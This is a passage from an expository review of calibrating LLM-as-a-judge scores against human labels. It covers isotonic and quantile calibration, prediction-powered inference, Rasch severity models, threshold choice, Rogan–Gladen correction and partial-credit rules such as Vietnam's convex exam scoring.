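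Quantile matching, the method in the last row, replaces each judge score with the human mark at the same percentile. A score higher than 40% of the judge's scores becomes the mark higher than 40% of the human marks. This reproduces the spread of the human marks, which is useful for reporting how many students reached each level. The method predicts the mark of a single essay poorly if the judge and the human markers agree only loosely.

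The weak correlation is enough to explain the poor result, which Sunkavalli attributes to overfitting. If the human marks have standard deviation σ and the judge's correlation with them is r, quantile matching has a typical error of about σ√(2(1 − r)), compared with σ√(1 − r²) for the best straight line. The study's figures imply that σ is about 180 points, and the average correlation is about 0.515. The formulas then give errors of 177 points for quantile matching and 154 for the straight line, almost exactly those in the table. Quantile matching therefore barely improved on giving every essay the average mark, which would have produced an error of about 180 points.

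Subasic and colleagues nevertheless ranked a form of quantile matching first overall. They used five collections of ratings from 1 to 5, and measured the average absolute error, the share of exact matches and how closely the distribution of calibrated scores resembled the human one. Quantile matching reproduced that distribution best. It also reduced the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points, within 0.01 of the best method's. The two studies use different scales and criteria for success, so they don't establish that one method is best for all purposes.

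Findings are more consistent on how many labels to collect. Subasic and colleagues found that fitting calibration methods to all the available labels at once gave an error only 4.3% lower than fitting them to a tenth of the labels. Stopping at a fixed 100 or 200 labels also worked better than five automatic stopping rules. The type of task mattered more than the number of labels. Calibration worked worst on BiGGen Bench, where every question has its own marking criteria, because one adjustment can't suit them all.

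A single constant also fails if a judge's severity depends on the quality of the work. Sunkavalli tested for this on four sets of English essays that two trained people had marked independently. To avoid mistaking a lucky high mark for real quality, Sunkavalli grouped the essays by one person's marks and measured the judges' errors against the other's. On two sets, all the judges were harsher, relative to the human marker, on better essays. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth mostly showed the reverse.

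Calibration can also fail at the top of the scale. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to match the scores of three LLM judges to 300 scores from an expert panel. The judges had been too strict, and calibration removed the average difference by raising their scores. Because the scale ends at 5, this squeezed the scores into a narrower range and left less room for good diagnoses to stand out.

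A calibration must be redone when the judge model changes. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the ENEM scores by 133 points on average, so a school that updated its judge between two exams would have seen a large drop unrelated to the students' work. Calibrating each version separately on 100 essays removed the shift on average. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study, but the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

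### The average mark or the probability of acceptance

A calibrated score can predict either the mark a person would give an answer or the probability that the person would accept it. In the example with ten answers, isotonic regression assigns an expected mark of 5.5 to the four answers with judge scores of 2 or 3. A program that compares expected marks with the person's threshold of 7 rejects all four, although the person accepted one of them. The program therefore reports that 40% of the answers are acceptable, when the true figure is 50%.

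Calibrating to the probability of acceptance avoids this error. The same four answers then each have a probability of 0.25, so together they count as one accepted answer, and all ten probabilities add up to five. The share of accepted answers is right even though the program hasn't identified which of the four the person would accept. Choosing a threshold for verdicts on individual answers is a separate decision.

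The choice of human labels also determines whether the calibrated score still gives partial credit. If annotators reject incomplete answers, calibrating to their binary labels will push a judge's 0.5 for the incomplete answer "Karl Marx" towards 0. An examiner who wants to give half marks for half an answer has to calibrate the judge against graded human marks. The human graders also need to follow a consistent rule, since calibration will reproduce the average of the marks they gave.

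### O*NET-Bench

The largest test of this distinction comes from O*NET-Bench, which Lyu and Thompson built from an existing survey of workers in the United States. The survey is organized around O*NET, a database of tasks in different occupations. Workers rated AI responses to tasks from occupations in which they said they had experience. They judged how a manager would view each response, from 1 for complete rework to 9 for superior quality with no edits. A 7 meant the response was just sufficient without edits. Lyu and Thompson used 45,796 of these ratings.

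They compared 33 judge configurations with the workers on 4,501 test ratings. The configurations came from six families of models and differed in their prompts, in whether they were given responses separately or together, and in whether they had extra training on the workers' ratings. Because the configurations are variations on a smaller number of models, they aren't 33 independent experiments.

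The workers accepted 61.1% of the responses. The judges' estimates for the same responses ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

| Grader | Average difference from workers (points on the 1–9 scale) | Share rated 7 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 0 | 61.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.91 | 97.9% |

GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest average difference from the workers' ratings of all the configurations, yet its estimate of the acceptable share was 17.3 percentage points too high. Its scores varied less than the workers' ratings and were concentrated near 7, so small differences moved many responses across the threshold for acceptability. Llama's estimate was even further off because it gave nearly every response an 8.

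A judge that orders responses well may still be poorly calibrated. Claude Opus 4.7 and a specially trained version of Qwen identified the better of two responses almost equally often, 59.5% and 59.6% of the time, but their average scores were 4.4 points apart. Lyu and Thompson also split the tasks in half 1,000 times, choosing a judge on one half and checking it on the other. Choosing the judge with the best ordering led to an average error of 10.5 percentage points in the share of responses rated acceptable. Choosing the judge whose acceptable share was closest to the workers' reduced the error to 5.8 points, while choosing the one with the smallest average bias raised it to 17.3.

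They then calibrated the scores with five-fold cross-validation, keeping all responses to a task in the same fold. The table gives the error in the estimated share of acceptable responses for the 32 configurations with nearly complete results.

| Method | Median error (percentage points) | Largest error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 24.0 | 58.1 |
| Constant shift, then threshold at 7 | 11.2 | 35.2 |
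| Linear fit, then threshold at 7 | 11.6 | 39.6 |
| Isotonic fit to the average rating, then threshold at 7 | 10.7 | 39.6 |
| Isotonic fit to acceptance, averaging the probabilities | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Constant that ignores the judge | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All three methods that calibrated to the average rating estimated that average almost exactly. Their estimates of the share of acceptable answers still had a median error of more than 10 points, because applying a threshold to an expected rating discards the variation around it. Calibrating directly to acceptance left an error of at most 0.1 points.

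The last row shows that an accurate estimate of the overall share is weak evidence that a judge can tell good responses from bad ones. If workers accept 61% of the labelled responses, a program can give each remaining response a probability of 0.61 and estimate the overall share almost perfectly, but it would also give the best and worst AI systems the same score. These judges were only slightly better than this constant at telling responses apart. After calibration, their scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual workers' ratings. The best judge's typical error in predicting a rating was 1.85 points, compared with a standard deviation of 1.94 in the ratings.

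The judges' errors may not fully explain that low figure. Only one worker rated each response, so a disagreement could come from an unusual worker as easily as from a bad judge. Even a judge that matched the average opinion of a hundred workers couldn't predict how the one who rated the response would differ from that average. Random differences of this kind would largely cancel out over many responses, so they can't explain why Claude Opus 4.7 scored responses more than 3 points below the workers.

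The benchmark also measures whether work is acceptable to a manager, which depends more on opinion than whether an answer matches a reference answer. The scores of an evaluator that checks who wrote *The Communist Manifesto* should explain far more than 8.5% of the variation in human labels. The arithmetic of calibrating to one quantity and reporting another is the same for both tasks.

### Combining a few human labels with many machine scores

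Sometimes the aim is only to estimate an average, such as the share of a system's answers that people would accept. A small set of human labels gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate, while a judge's scores on thousands of answers give a precise estimate that may be biased. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that LLM judges are known to be biased away from the extreme categories.

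Prediction-powered inference combines the two. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the labelled answers to measure the judge's average error, and then subtract that error from the judge's average on the unlabelled answers:

estimate = average judge score on unlabelled answers − average of (judge score − human label) on labelled answers.

Suppose a judge accepts 70% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On another 100 answers, the judge accepts 72 and a person accepts 60, so the judge is too lenient by 12 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 70 − 12 = 58%.

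With n labelled and N unlabelled answers, the 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 √(V<sub>difference</sub> / n + V<sub>judge</sub> / N).

V<sub>difference</sub> is the variance of the judge's score minus the human label, and V<sub>judge</sub> is the variance of the judge's scores. The second term is tiny when N is large, so the precision depends mainly on how much the judge's error varies from answer to answer. A judge that scored every answer too high by the same amount would be nearly as useful as a perfect one.

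| Basis of the estimate | Disagreements on the 100 labelled answers | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | – | ±9.6 |
| Labels and a good judge | 16 | ±7.5 |
| Labels and a poor judge | 40 | ±12.2 |

Both judges in the table accept 72 of the 100 answers, so their average error is the same. With the good judge, the 100 human labels give an estimate about as precise as 160 human labels would alone. The poor judge leaves the estimate unbiased but makes it less precise than using the human labels alone. A common remedy is to weight the judge's scores less when they are less closely related to the human labels.

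The correction is valid only if the labelled answers are representative of the rest. If researchers label mostly easy questions, they will mostly measure the judge's error on easy questions. They also need to measure the error on labels they didn't use to calibrate the judge. Isotonic regression produces scores whose average exactly equals the average of the labels it was fitted to, so its average error on those labels is always zero, which makes the method look more precise than it is.

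Accurate predictions can greatly reduce the number of human labels needed in some fields, but Lyu and Thompson found almost no reduction on O\*NET-Bench. They repeatedly treated only 5% to 50% of the test ratings as available and used judges to help estimate the rest. When they also recalibrated the judge within the labelled sample, the confidence intervals were wider than with human ratings alone at every number of labels they tried. Without recalibration and with a suitable weight for the judge, the typical error ranged from 4% smaller to 2% larger than with human ratings alone. At full weight, it was up to 80% larger.

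This is because the judges' scores are only weakly related to the ratings. If a judge's scores explain a share R² of the variance in the human labels, a weighted linear correction can at best multiply the standard error by √(1 − R²). With an R² of 0.085, that reduces the standard error by 4.3%, which is equivalent to needing about one-twelfth fewer labels for the same precision. An R² of 0.75 would halve the standard error, which is equivalent to needing three-quarters fewer labels.

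The method also extends beyond simple averages. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search engines, where people judge individual documents but the metric scores the whole list of results for a query.

### Separating severity from quality

The methods so far compare a judge's scores with human labels and correct the difference. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, instead treats each grade as a result of the answerer's ability, the question's difficulty and the grader's severity. It suits cases in which several graders mark overlapping sets of answers. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) points out that if differences in severity are ignored, a system marked mainly by lenient judges can outrank a better one marked by severe judges.

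On a scale with ordered grades, the model compares the probability of each grade k with that of the grade just below it:

log(P<sub>k</sub> / P<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ − δ − α − τ<sub>k</sub>.

Here θ is the answerer's ability, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the grader's severity and τ<sub>k</sub> is the difficulty of the step up to grade k. The unit is the logit, and adding one logit multiplies the odds of the higher grade by about 2.7. A program finds the values that best fit all the grades together.

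Suppose an answerer of ability 1 faces a question of difficulty 0, which can be graded 0, 0.5 or 1. The step from 0 to 0.5 has a difficulty of −1, and the step from 0.5 to 1 a difficulty of 2. Two graders differ only in severity.

| Grader | Probability of 0 | Probability of 0.5 | Probability of 1 | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (severity 0) | 9% | 67% | 24% | 0.58 |
| Severe (severity 1) | 24% | 67% | 9% | 0.42 |

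The model attributes the gap between 0.58 and 0.42 to the graders and gives the answerer the same ability in both cases. It also doesn't assume that grades are evenly spaced. In this example, some credit is easy to get and full credit is hard, but a simple average of the grades treats the two steps as equal because each is worth half a mark.

The estimated steps can also show that a middle grade is never the most likely one, whatever the quality of the answer. This happens when the step up to that grade is harder than the next step. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments using a questionnaire about hate speech. The steps between answer options were in no consistent order for the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide, yet the models agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758. For an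 evaluator that scores answers 0, 0.5 or 1, the same check could show whether 0.5 is the most likely score at any level of answer quality.

Without human labels, the model can only estimate each grader's severity relative to the others. If all the judges are too strict, their shared strictness becomes the baseline. Sunkavalli avoided this by using human scores to set the scale's zero point. Eleven of the 12 judges were more severe than the human markers, and the panel averaged 88 points below them, so comparing the judges only with one another would have hidden much of the problem.

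*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the model separately to human and LLM ratings of summaries. It replaces question difficulty with a severity for each quality being rated, since high marks may be harder to get for some qualities than for others.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a related model that can compare graders and AI systems in the same analysis. It treats each grade as a range on a hidden continuous scale and estimates the boundaries between the ranges from the data. The grader and the system that wrote the answer each shift the answer's position on that scale. A further term can capture whether a grader is unusually generous to one system, which a single severity value can't. The paper's demonstrations use simulated grades, so they show what the method can detect but don't measure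 how biased real judges are.

The basic Rasch model also assumes that each grader is equally severe on weak and strong work, which was not true for some of the essay sets. Researchers can add terms to account for varying severity, but each term needs more data to estimate. With only one judge and a set of human labels, a linear or isotonic fit is simpler and makes the same correction easier to inspect.

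## Where should the line between correct and incorrect be drawn?

People often convert graded scores into binary verdicts, even after careful calibration. An accuracy table counts each answer as right or wrong, an exam board passes or fails each student, and a developer filtering a dataset keeps or discards each item. The usual method is to set a threshold and accept every answer that scores at or above it.

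A threshold discards partial credit. In *QEDBENCH*, where a proof passes with a score of 0.9 or more, human experts gave GPT-5 Pro's proofs an average of 0.84 and passed 76.8% of them. Passing proofs score between 0.9 and 1, so the failed ones, which the pass rate counts as zero, must have averaged between 0.3 and 0.64.

Thresholds can also hide disagreement or exaggerate it. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compared two LLM judges that scored 100 answers in steps of 0.1. The judges gave different scores to seven answers, but in five of those cases both scores fell on the same side of the threshold. Thresholds can exaggerate disagreement when scores cluster near them, as in O\*NET-Bench, where a judge with almost no average bias misjudged the share of acceptable work by 17 percentage points.

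### Conventional thresholds

Researchers often set the threshold by convention, and the conventions differ. The last column of the table shows the lowest passing score, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Study | Scale | Counts as correct or acceptable | Lowest passing score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Complementing Self-Consistency* | 0 to 1, in tenths | above 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Yu and colleagues (search results) | 0 to 3 | 2 or more | 0.67 |
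| Li and colleagues (*PEDANTS*) | 1 to 5 | 4 or more | 0.75 |
| Lyu and Thompson (O\*NET-Bench) | 1 to 9 | 7 or more | 0.75 |
| *QEDBENCH* | 0 to 1, six values | 0.9 or more | 0.90 |

An answer 70% of the way up the scale would pass in the first two studies and fail in the other three. The thresholds aren't strictly comparable, because the score descriptions differ between studies. The wording of a rule can also matter. If "Karl Marx" gets 0.5, it passes under "at least 0.5" but fails under "above 0.5".

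Li and colleagues note in *CFMatch* that token F1, the score based on shared words, has no agreed threshold. Their later work on PEDANTS gives two examples that no single threshold can separate. "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" is correct and "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021" is not, but both have a token F1 of 0.5. PEDANTS therefore combines word overlap with the type of question and the marking rule that seems to apply, so a date needs a closer match than a name.

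### Tuned thresholds and whether they transfer

Researchers can instead choose the threshold that best reproduces a set of human labels. Bulian and colleagues did this in 2022, choosing each threshold on their training data and then testing it on other answers.

| Scoring method | Agreement with human labels, threshold of 0.5 | Agreement, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 75.95% | 82.93% |
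| BERTScore | 70.27% | 70.87% |
| BEM | 89.66% | 89.84% |

BEM gained almost nothing because it was trained on human labels, so its score estimates the probability that a rater accepts the answer. If that probability is above 0.5, accepting the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, so 0.5 is already the best threshold for accuracy.

The default threshold remained effective even though raters had accepted about 70% of the training answers but only 45% of the test answers. However, a small gain from tuning doesn't prove that a score is well calibrated, because no threshold helps much if the score separates right answers from wrong ones badly. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts, also gained less than a point from tuning, and it finished 19 points behind BEM.

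BEM's verdicts agreed reasonably well with human judgments on new material. They matched the researchers' judgments on 87% of 300 answers to NQ-open questions. In *Encyclopedic VQA* (2023), a set of questions about images, they matched an expert's on 96% of answers. BEM was stricter in 3% of cases and the expert in 1%. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that programs that check claims against documents differ in how much they depend on threshold tuning. Without it, performance fell by only 0.4% for one of the paper's own models but by 9.2% for another system.

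Evidence is mixed on whether a threshold tuned on one dataset works on another. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) tuned thresholds for several metrics on two collections of summaries. All the metrics needed a higher threshold, on average, on one collection than on the other, so a single threshold would probably work badly on at least one of them.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, found that thresholds transferred better. Their methods score how likely each claim or sentence in a long response is to be true, without a reference answer. They measured the verdicts by F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted items that are true) and recall (the share of true items that are accepted). Moving a threshold between biographies and questions on science and geography lowered F1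 by at most 0.03 for claims and 0.05 for sentences.

Part of this success may be an artefact of using F1 as the measure. On the science and geography claims, three different scoring methods each reached an F1 of about 0.844, which is also the score for accepting every claim if 73% of the claims are true. The tuned thresholds may therefore have been so low that they rejected very few claims, which would make them easy to transfer but not very useful.

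Moving a threshold from one scoring method to another is riskier. In the worst case that Bouchard and colleagues report, F1 for sentences fell from 0.699 to 0.209. Two LLM judges can need different thresholds even with the same instructions. In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had judges score how well each step of a model's medical reasoning matched a step in a clinical guideline. After comparing the scores with human labels, they set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.9 for Qwen3-8B, and at 0.2 for BERTScore. A developer who changes the judge should therefore choose the threshold again.

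A threshold, like a calibration, needs testing on held-out labels. *ASSESS* (2025), which compares mathematical statements written in a formal language, chose each graded metric's threshold to maximise kappa on the test benchmark itself. Competing methods that return only yes or no had no threshold to adjust, so the comparison somewhat favours the graded metrics.

### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

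False acceptances and false rejections often differ in how much harm they do, but tuning a threshold for accuracy gives them equal weight. If students can appeal, they will probably challenge a false rejection, but few will report a mark they didn't deserve. On a safety exam, a false acceptance could put an unqualified person in charge of equipment.

With a calibrated probability of acceptance, the best threshold follows from the two costs. Let p be the probability that a human grader would accept the answer, c<sub>FA</sub> the cost of a false acceptance and c<sub>FR</sub> the cost of a false rejection. Accepting the answer is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)c<sub>FA</sub>. Rejecting it has an expected cost of p·c<sub>FR</sub>. Accepting is at least as good when

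(1 − p)c<sub>FA</sub> ≤ p·c<sub>FR</sub>,

which rearranges to

p ≥ c<sub>FA</sub> / (c<sub>FA</sub> + c<sub>FR</sub>).

The threshold is 1/2 when a false acceptance and a false rejection are equally bad. If a false acceptance is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, and if a false rejection is three times as bad, it falls to 0.25. For example, suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, and the loss is 3 for a false acceptance and 1 for a false rejection. Accepting the answer has an expected loss of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and rejecting it has an expected loss of 0.6, so the evaluator should reject it even though it is probably correct.

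Only the relative harm of the two kinds of error matters, and a rough estimate of it is often enough. *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to select videos from a set of 1,047 based on their metadata. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, replacing the threshold of 0.5 with a tuned one raised precision from 0.199 to 0.286 and lowered recall from 0.935 to 0.604. If the set were scaled to contain 1,000 good videos, the model would keep 935 of them at 0.5, along with about 3,760 unsuitable ones. At the tuned threshold, it would keep 604 good videos and about 1,510 unsuitable ones. The tuned threshold is better unless losing a good video is at least about seven times as bad as keeping an unsuitable one. That could easily be true if good videos are rare and people check the selection afterwards.

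The formula works only for probabilities, not for similarity scores or shares of correct content. For instance, a token F1 threshold of 0.75 would accept "Karl Marx and Friedrich Nietzsche", which scores 0.80.

### Correcting the reported share

A threshold that suits individual decisions can still give the wrong total. An evaluator that rejects every answer with less than a 75% chance of acceptance will usually report too few correct answers. If the evaluator's error rates are known, the total can be corrected without changing any verdict.

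In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested language models on questions about South Korean fire-safety law that members of the public had sent to the National Fire Agency, using the agency's replies as reference answers. GPT-4o judged the models' answers, and two of the researchers checked its verdicts on its own answers.

| | Humans accept | Humans reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
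| Judge accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge agreed with the humans on 88.3% of the answers, but nearly all its errors were false rejections, so it understated the share of correct answers by 9.9 percentage points. Chae and colleagues say that it could reject answers that were true but underspecified, which the human raters accepted. Their examples also suggest that when the agency's reply was short, the judge tended to penalize answers that were more detailed than the reply. The judge's prompt asked for a 1 only if the answer was correct and "sufficiently comprehensive", and otherwise a 0. Because there were no scores in between, the underspecified answers could not be accepted by lowering a threshold.

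The Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from medical testing, corrects the total. It uses two rates:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of human-accepted answers that the judge accepts, here 61.2 / 72.0 = 0.850.
- **Specificity** is the share of human-rejected answers that the judge rejects, here 27.1 / 28.0 = 0.968.

If the true share of acceptable answers is θ, the judge accepts a share

q = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

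Solving for θ gives

θ = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the answers in the table, the formula gives (0.621 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.850 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.72. The result has to match the human figure because the rates come from the same answers. The formula becomes useful when people have labelled only some of the answers. Chae and colleagues also report the judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with different legal documents supplied. If the judge's error rates were the same in each case, the corrected shares would be as follows.

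| Documents supplied to GPT-4o | Judge accepted | Rogan–Gladen estimate | Judge's share plus 9.9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 26.0% | 34.4% |
| Five found by a search program | 44.0% | 49.9% | 53.9% |
| The relevant documents | 59.0% | 68.2% | 68.9% |

The last column adds the judge's average error on the labelled answers, as the simplest form of prediction-powered inference would. This overcorrects when few answers are right, because a judge can falsely reject only right answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Rogan–Gladen estimate stays unbiased when the share of correct answers changes, provided the two error rates are known and constant. It also shows that the direction of bias in the judge's uncorrected score depends on the true share. By the paper's formula, this judge understates any share above about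 18% and overstates any share below it.

The correction adds uncertainty because the error rates are estimates. If the rates came from 200 labelled answers, 144 of them acceptable, the margin of error on the estimate of 49.9% would be about ±4.5 percentage points, even with unlimited judge verdicts. The formula can be useless when there are too few labels of one kind. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether the films and products that language models recommended existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

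The estimate can be negative when the judge accepts fewer answers than expected from false acceptances alone. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often pairs of reviewers' comments were similar, and set negative estimates to zero.

The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, shrinks as the judge gets worse, which magnifies every error in the inputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when researchers measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and use them to correct another model's scores. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. In one comparison, using shared error rates led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse.

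For example, a judge might accept 90% of right answers from both models, but also accept 20% of model A's wrong answers and 50% of model B's, perhaps because B writes more persuasively. If A is right 60% of the time and B 50%, the judge accepts 62% of A's answers and 70% of B's. Correcting both figures with A's error rates gives the true 60% for A but 71% for B, so B's false lead grows from 8 points to 11. To avoid this, researchers need human labels for each model they compare, which uses up much of the saving from an automatic judge.

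### Sending doubtful answers to people

An evaluator can use two thresholds instead of one, accepting answers that score above the higher threshold, rejecting those below the lower one and referring the rest to human graders.

The costs determine the width of the band. Suppose that a human check costs c<sub>H</sub> and always gives the right verdict. Referring an answer is worthwhile if it costs less than accepting the answer and less than rejecting it, which is true when

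c<sub>H</sub> / c<sub>FR</sub> < p < 1 − c<sub>H</sub> / c<sub>FA</sub>.

| Cost of false acceptance | Cost of false rejection | Threshold without referral | Band to refer if a check costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.20 to 0.93 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.80 |

As the penalty assigned to each check rises, the band of scores sent for checking narrows around the single threshold. If both kinds of error carry a penalty of 1, the band disappears once the penalty for a check reaches 0.5, because guessing is then no worse on average than checking, even for the most doubtful answers.

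Referring answers to people is most useful when the errors are concentrated in a few answers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), LLM judges with the basic prompt made 406 errors on a task about accuracy, 359 of them on items that the benchmark classes as ambiguous. The published error rates imply that these items accounted for about 8% of the verdicts, so sending them to people could have removed up to 88% of the errors. A real evaluator would do less well, because it has to recognize the ambiguous items from its own scores and won't refer mistakes that it scores confidently. People may also disagree about ambiguous items, so human review doesn't always settle them.

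A cheaper option is to refer doubtful answers to another judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a cascade, in which a fallback judge takes over some cases. On HealthBench, a set of health questions with marking criteria, the cascade was 80.0% accurate, compared with 78.5% for the best single judge. But on all seven of the paper's sets of ordered ratings, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. A second judge is therefore likely to repeat many of the first one's mistakes and can't fully replace a human grader.

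### Pass marks set by experts

The methods so far assume that people already know which answers are good enough. In educational testing, that is often the main question, and exam boards may ask a panel of subject experts to answer it. The best-known procedure is the Angoff method, which the American psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. Each expert imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates the probability that this candidate would get each question right. Adding up an expert's probabilities gives the candidate's expected score, and the average of these scores across the panel becomes the pass mark.

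For example, if an expert estimates a borderline candidate's chances of answering five questions correctly as 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the candidate's expected score is 3.0 out of 5. If two colleagues arrive at 3.4 and 2.9, the pass mark is the average of the three, 3.1. A student then needs four correct answers under right-or-wrong marking, but only 3.5 marks if half marks are allowed. For questions with partial credit, the experts estimate the borderline candidate's average mark instead of a probability.

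The pass mark depends on how the experts picture a hypothetical candidate, and two experts may imagine candidates of quite different ability. Panels therefore often discuss their estimates and revise them after seeing how real candidates performed. Panels also assume a certain standard of marking when they set the pass mark. If an LLM judge is more severe than the human markers they had in mind, its scores need calibrating before the pass mark is applied.

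An Angoff pass mark applies to a whole test, so it can't be used to judge whether a single answer is correct, but the idea of a borderline case can still help. O\*NET-Bench describes a 7 as just sufficient, which gives raters a specific case to compare each response with. A rule such as "4 out of 5" with no description of the score leaves each grader to decide what a 4 is.

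## How much credit should a partly right answer earn?

A pass mark sets how many marks are enough, but someone must also decide how many marks each answer earns. Even if an evaluator perfectly identifies that "Karl Marx" contains one of the two required names, the answer could deserve 0, 0.3 or 0.5. The evaluator also needs a credit rule, a function that converts how much of an answer is right into marks, and choosing that rule requires a judgment about how much incomplete knowledge is worth.

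### Three credit rules

An all-or-nothing rule gives full marks to a complete answer and zero to any other. A proportional rule gives every part the same value, so three right parts out of four earn 0.75. A convex rule gives each additional right part more credit than the one before it.

Since 2025, Vietnam's national high school graduation exam has used a convex rule for questions that consist of four true/false statements.

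| Statements right | All-or-nothing | Proportional | Vietnam's convex rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fourth right statement adds 0.50 under the Vietnamese rule, as much as the first three together.

The three rules also reward guessing differently. A student who flips a coin for every statement gets 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 right with probabilities of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. The expected mark is 1/16, or 0.0625, under the all-or-nothing rule and 0.50 under the proportional rule. Under the convex rule it is

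(4 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.50 + 1 × 1.00) / 16 = 0.306.

Proportional credit therefore gives half marks to someone who knows nothing. Most students know some of the statements and guess the rest, and their expected marks are as follows.

| Statements known, others guessed | All-or-nothing | Proportional | Vietnam's convex rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
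| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A student who knows three of the four statements averages exactly 0.75 under the convex rule, and students who know fewer average more than the share they know. The rule follows what students know more closely than proportional credit does, even though it gives partly right answers less credit than their share of right statements. A convex rule needs some other justification for questions such as who wrote a book, because a blind guess at a name almost never succeeds.

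### What the Vietnamese rule changes

In *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models 632 questions from 21 official Vietnamese exams in 11 subjects. The education ministry publishes the answer keys, and each statement is either true or false, so no grader had to interpret the answers. Any difference between two marks for the same answers comes from the credit rule alone.

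The table shows the average mark for each four-statement question. The proportional mark is the share of statements the model judged correctly.

| Model | Proportional rule | Official convex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.973 | 0.949 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.967 | 0.948 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.935 | 0.881 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.926 | 0.884 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.920 | 0.867 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.896 | 0.830 |
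| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.842 | 0.735 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.756 | 0.597 |

The order of the models barely changes. Qwen3.5-27B overtakes Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.003, which is too little to matter. It can do so because, under a convex rule, the mark depends on how mistakes are spread across questions as well as how many there are. With Sonnet's share of right statements, a model could average anywhere from 0.869, if it never made more than one mistake in a question, to 0.932, if its mistakes were concentrated in as few questions as possible.

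The change looks much larger when the model is compared with students. On the 2025 History exam, proportional credit would put Qwen3.5-27B at the 90th percentile of 481,293 candidates, while the official rule puts it at the 77th. These questions carry 4 of the exam's 10 marks. At its average loss of 0.042 per question, the model would lose only 0.17 marks, so its loss on this exam was probably larger than average.

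The 90th percentile also comes from an uneven comparison, because the model's marks are proportional and the students' marks are official. The students would also gain from proportional credit. The 13 places are therefore the error from marking the model and the students by different rules, not the distance the model would fall if everyone switched rules together.

The 2026 Biology exam shows how much the grouping of mistakes can matter. Nguyen and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-27B with a baseline that entered the same true/false pattern for every question without reading the question. Both got 11 of the 16 statements right.

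| | Right statements in each question | Convex | Proportional | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3, 2, 3, 3 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0 |
| Fixed pattern | 2, 4, 1, 4 | 2.35 | 2.75 | 2 |

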